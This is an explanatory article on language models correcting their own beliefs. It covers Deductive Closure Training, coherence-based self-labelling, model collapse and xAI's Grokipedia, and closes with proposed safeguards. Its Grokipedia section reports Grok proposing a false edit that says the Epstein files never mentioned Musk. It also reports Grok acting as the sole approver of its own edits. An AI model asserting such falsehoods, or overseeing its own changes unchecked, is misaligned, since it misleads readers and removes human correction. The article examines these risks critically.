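A badly chosen implication can make the model reject a true claim. Suppose the model rates a true seed 0.9 but attaches an "implication" that does not follow from it, and rates that implication 0.05. Accepting the seed scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and rejecting it scores 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the model rejects it. As a safeguard, the model can first check that each claim follows from the seed or contradicts it.

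Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The model wrote all the training claims itself.

| Training | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Seeds the model rated as likely | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |
| Full method with double-checking | 83.7% |

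The consistency step added 6 points to the score. Without it, adding implications and contradictions gave a lower score than training on the seeds alone. The figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points, and the difference between training on the seeds alone and using the full method was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". After training, the model accepted both claims in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%, and judged both correctly in 49.6%, up from 36.8%. In the remaining 31%, it rejected both or accepted only the false one.

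The same procedure can spread a correction from outside the model. The developer marks the seed as true, and the model trains on what follows from it. In a test where the answers depended on ten new facts and their consequences, accuracy was 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on the facts and 30.0% with Deductive Closure Training. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. For the directive, a developer could supply "two years" and have the model work out the advice about shredding.

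### When training on its own claims should help

Akyürek and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a model can become more accurate on a given question by training on text it wrote.

- When a seed leads the model to that question, the model's answer to the seed is right with at least some probability $p^*$.
- Seeing a correct seed answer raises the model's chance of answering the new question correctly, on average, by a factor of at least $1/p^*$.

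Suppose that 80% of the seed answers are right and that the model answers the new question correctly 40% of the time without seeing them. Training teaches the model to reproduce the answers it gave after seeing the seeds. For the correct seeds alone to maintain the 40% accuracy, a correct seed answer must raise the model's accuracy to at least 50%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Any right answers that follow wrong seeds add to this.

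If only 30% of the seed answers were right, the chance would have to rise from 40% to 133%, which is impossible. So the guarantee covers only subjects on which the model is mostly right. It also applies to a simplified method with one implication for each seed, unlimited seeds and no consistency step. It therefore does not explain what the consistency step contributed on CREAK.

A stable false belief passes the consistency step easily. Suppose the seed is "Employers must keep working-time records for at least one year, and no longer", and the model rates it 0.9. It gives 0.8 to the implication about shredding after 18 months and 0.1 to the contradicting two-year rule. Accepting the seed scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, while rejecting it scores at most 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. The model then trains on the error and its consequence, and will probably rate both higher next time.

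### Later methods

Deductive Closure Training checks each seed against a handful of related claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole dataset so that the labels fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

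where $\alpha$ sets how much the first part counts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Without the second, the search could simply label every claim "true".

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and takes the label that the model finds most probable, given those already in place.
3. It changes labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to one question.
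4. It keeps the result if the score has risen. It sometimes keeps a lower score too, less often as the search goes on, so that early mistakes do not trap it.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the labels it had produced for TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The model then classified 90.9% of new answers correctly, compared with 92.0% after training on the official labels and 81.9% after training on labels from GPT-4o. Burns and colleagues' 2022 truth-direction method reached 63.0%.

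The model's own labels probably did not teach it new facts. Official labels with random errors added, up to the same error rate, gave clearly worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels work better because they match its own understanding of what is correct. If so, the method brings out a distinction the model has already learned, between what is true and what people often say. The method failed when there was no such distinction to find. The model did no better than chance when asked which of two poems was better, where "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun.

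TruthfulQA had been public for years, so the answers may have been in Llama's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues could not check this. But they also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with data that was certainly not in its corpus. Overall, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it scored lower on mathematics and code.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats all of a model's answers as one joint prediction, which is coherent if each answer is probable given the others. The paper proves that preferring coherent answers helps most when the probabilities come from a model that closely matches the source of the right answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest match available. The proof concerns a lower limit on accuracy, which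 may be far below the accuracy a model actually reaches, but it shows that the supervision comes from the pretraining data. If that data taught the model an error, preferring coherent answers does not push the model to correct it.

Too much optimisation can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues let a model with 1 billion weights revise its answers to school mathematics problems for 40 rounds, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked about halfway through, at an average of 45.9% across runs, although picking each run's best round afterwards exaggerates the peak. In early trials the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. The researchers reduced this problem by generating half of the new answers from the starting context instead of the revised one.

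The tests so far used tidy data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several unsupervised methods, including a variant of Wen's that needs less compute, on data with features that might distract a model from the truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of political statements that PolitiFact had checked, but every type of method except one produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

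The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, they labelled both with about the same confidence. Two kinds of probe did significantly worse when every claim in their training set was correct. This matters for self-correction because most of a model's beliefs are true, so any sample of them will contain few false ones. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people use these methods where they have no right answers to compare with.

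### Training on what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that verified text was not the most helpful training data for three models with about 7 billion weights each. The researchers had each model write ten descriptions of each subject, split the descriptions into single claims, and removed doubtful claims with one of two filters. One filter kept only claims that a Wikipedia article supported, and the other kept only claims that a truth probe classified as true from the model's activations. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported when the fine-tuned models wrote about new people.

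| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text, filtered by a probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The probe's selection also gave the best results for plots of books and films and for medical terms, though in one case by only 0.1 points. It contained more errors than Wikipedia, so the accuracy of the training text cannot explain its advantage. A likely reason is that unfamiliar facts, even true ones, train a model to state things it has not properly learned, while familiar facts train it to keep to what it has learned. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for product questions, where training a model on its own answers reduced hallucination about as much as training it on GPT-4o's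 answers.

Part of the improvement over the untrained models came from writing less, which avoids errors without teaching the model the facts it lacks. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 11, and it declined 29% of requests, up from 1%. The researchers matched the lengths of the training texts, so brevity does not explain the differences between the trained versions.

The method also does not remove stable false beliefs. If the probe classifies "one year" as true, the claim stays in the training text and the model trains on it again. A probe that tracks likelihood instead of belief, a risk that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also describes, would leave widespread errors in the text too. The model also did not make the correction entirely on its own, because the researchers needed Wikipedia to label claims about 250 other people to train the biography probe.

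### When judge and learner share an error

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims. Of these, 800 are true, 120 are slips that it would not repeat, and 80 express false beliefs that it states consistently. When the same model judges the claims, it removes 90% of the slips, none of the false beliefs, and 5% of the true claims. The last column shows an independent judge that catches 90% of both kinds of error. All the figures are invented.

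| | Written | Kept by the same model | Kept by an independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Slips | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Steady false beliefs | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 10.8% | 2.6% |

When the model judges its own work, its error rate falls by nearly half, but its steady false beliefs rise from 8% of the text to 9.4%. They also rise from 40% of the errors to 87%. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would miss this. If the model trains on this text, it sees those beliefs slightly more often than it stated them before.

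The errors can grow much faster if the model also edits its corpus. A model that believes the period is one year may mark the correct "two years" in the English text of the directive as a mistake and change it. The next model then trains on a corpus with "one year" in both languages. The edit has removed the contradiction that might have exposed the error, and training does not filter out an error that is worded consistently.

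### Training on model-written text

Rewriting a corpus replaces text by people with text by a model, which has a drawback even if no sentence is false. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes how models gradually lose information about the original data when each one trains on the output of the one before. Researchers call this model collapse, and any bias in what a model learns speeds it up.

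Rare facts are at particular risk. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and that a model with exactly the right frequencies writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

If each new model trains only on the previous one's documents, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 63% after three. Once the fact is gone, no later model can recover it from the text.

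The loss may be hard to notice because language models can stay fluent while becoming less accurate. *SynthSentry* (2026) takes this problem as its starting point. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated training on synthetic data can strengthen what a model already does well and weaken what it does badly, which an average score could also hide.

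*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work that prevented collapse by keeping the original data and all later additions in the training set, or by limiting the share of synthetic data. But keeping the original data also keeps its errors, so the developer still has to label or outweigh them.

Some researchers already use models to improve pretraining text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a fully trained model helps train a new one by reading the beginning of a natural document, rewriting what follows, and judging possible continuations for quality, safety and factuality. The method starts from natural text, but the new model's factual beliefs still depend partly on the old model's.

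### Grok and Grokipedia

In 2025 Elon Musk announced a much larger version of this idea for Grok, which his company xAI had promoted as a model for "maximum truth-seeking". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Grok would revise its training material by "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Musk said this was needed because models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked users of X to send in "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

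This was a statement of intent. It does not establish that xAI rewrote the corpus or trained any model on a rewritten one.

xAI did release an encyclopaedia, Grokipedia, on 27 October 2025. As Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, reports for PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. He promised that the site would far exceed Wikipedia in breadth, depth and accuracy. It had 885,279 articles by November.

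Tuquero found that many of the articles were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia, sometimes without the references. The article on Monday was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but included none of Wikipedia's 22 sources. Where Grok had added something, the evidence was often missing or wrong. It wrote that the father of the singer Feist died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 list of rock songs. Many pages carried the words "Fact-checked by Grok", but readers could not see what anyone had changed. These were selected examples, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

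*Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, February 2026) reported an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Grok's own suggestions for edits had risen sharply in December and now made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok also decided which suggestions to accept. It accepted two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, so it did not approve everything it proposed, but these rates do not show whether it rejected the right ones.

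On 31 January, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although they had done so several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the edit. In another case, Grok rejected its own suggestion about a politician's quarrel with a television host as too trivial. That was a judgement of relevance, so it is not evidence that Grok can recognise its own factual errors.

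Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a security and trust programme at Cornell Tech, told CJR that he would not trust Grok alone with any fact-checking. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected to the concentration of control, calling the site "one person's encyclopedia project". He said that much of the process was invisible and that outsiders did not know how far Musk could influence it. The worry had some basis, because in February 2025 an xAI employee had told Grok, in its standing instructions, to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change and called it unauthorised.

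The site then stopped correcting itself. *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported in August that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April and that xAI had given no explanation. About 13,000 edits were waiting, according to *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* (Antipov, 2026). *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (Monakhova, 2026) reported that Grok later resumed its reviews, including those of the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. Because Grok was the only reviewer, one fault had held up every correction for months, including those from people who knew the right answer.

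Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors but thought Grokipedia showed that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. That would make a model more useful for proposing corrections than for approving them.

None of this reporting establishes that xAI trains Grok on Grokipedia. CJR found that ChatGPT sometimes draws on Grokipedia articles in its answers, so the articles can reach other models either way. A developer collecting web pages for a new corpus could also collect Grok's mistakes, and a fact-checker that searches the web could count those mistakes as support.

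### Safeguards

The most important protection is evidence that did not come from the model. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of getting models to revise their answers without changing their weights in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* One method, Reflexion, has a model criticise its answer and try again. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the models answered 80.8% correctly on average before revision. Reflexion lowered this to 69.5% when the models had only their own knowledge and raised it to 88.0% when they could use outside tools. Another method, Self-Refine, reached 85.5% without tools, so a model can sometimes improve its answers alone. The tests used only about 100 questions from each set.

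A second safeguard is to have a different judge approve the changes. The judge should have different training data or sources where possible. It should also see the evidence before the first model's verdict, because models can be swayed by being told that someone agrees with an answer.

The developer should record every change so that other people can check it. An entry for the directive might look like this.

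| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | "au moins un an", French text of Article 9(b), 23 March 2002 |
| New text | "au moins deux ans", with a note of the earlier wording |
| Evidence | The official corrigendum |
| Who proposed it | The model under correction |
| Who approved it | A different model and a lawyer |
| Where it applies | All French copies that the search found, with the originals kept |
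| How to undo it | Restore the originals and remove the added weights |

Fact-checkers need such records too. PolitiFact listed a statement about the Nobel Prize ceremony among Grokipedia's errors, but the statement was correct. In December 2025, PolitiFact removed the criticism and published a notice explaining the change.

To make a correction reversible, the developer has to keep the original documents and a copy of the model from before the change. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights makes reversal easier, because removing them restores the old model exactly. Reversal is harder when later corrections depend on earlier ones. If the model used a mistaken correction to judge a hundred other claims, undoing that correction leaves those hundred verdicts in place. The log should therefore list which earlier corrections each verdict relied on, so that the developer can recheck the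 affected verdicts.

People should decide what to do with disputed claims and value judgements. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues show that a model can sort political statements by their leaning when it is trying to sort them by truth. Such a model could remove one side's claims from its corpus, and its confidence would not indicate the mistake. No one should make these decisions alone, especially about claims concerning themselves.

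People also need to check a random sample of the model's work, because its own scores cannot reveal errors it shares with its judge. If they check 299 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the claims are wrong. The sample has to include claims the model left alone as well as those it changed, because a model that believes in the one-year period would never flag it.
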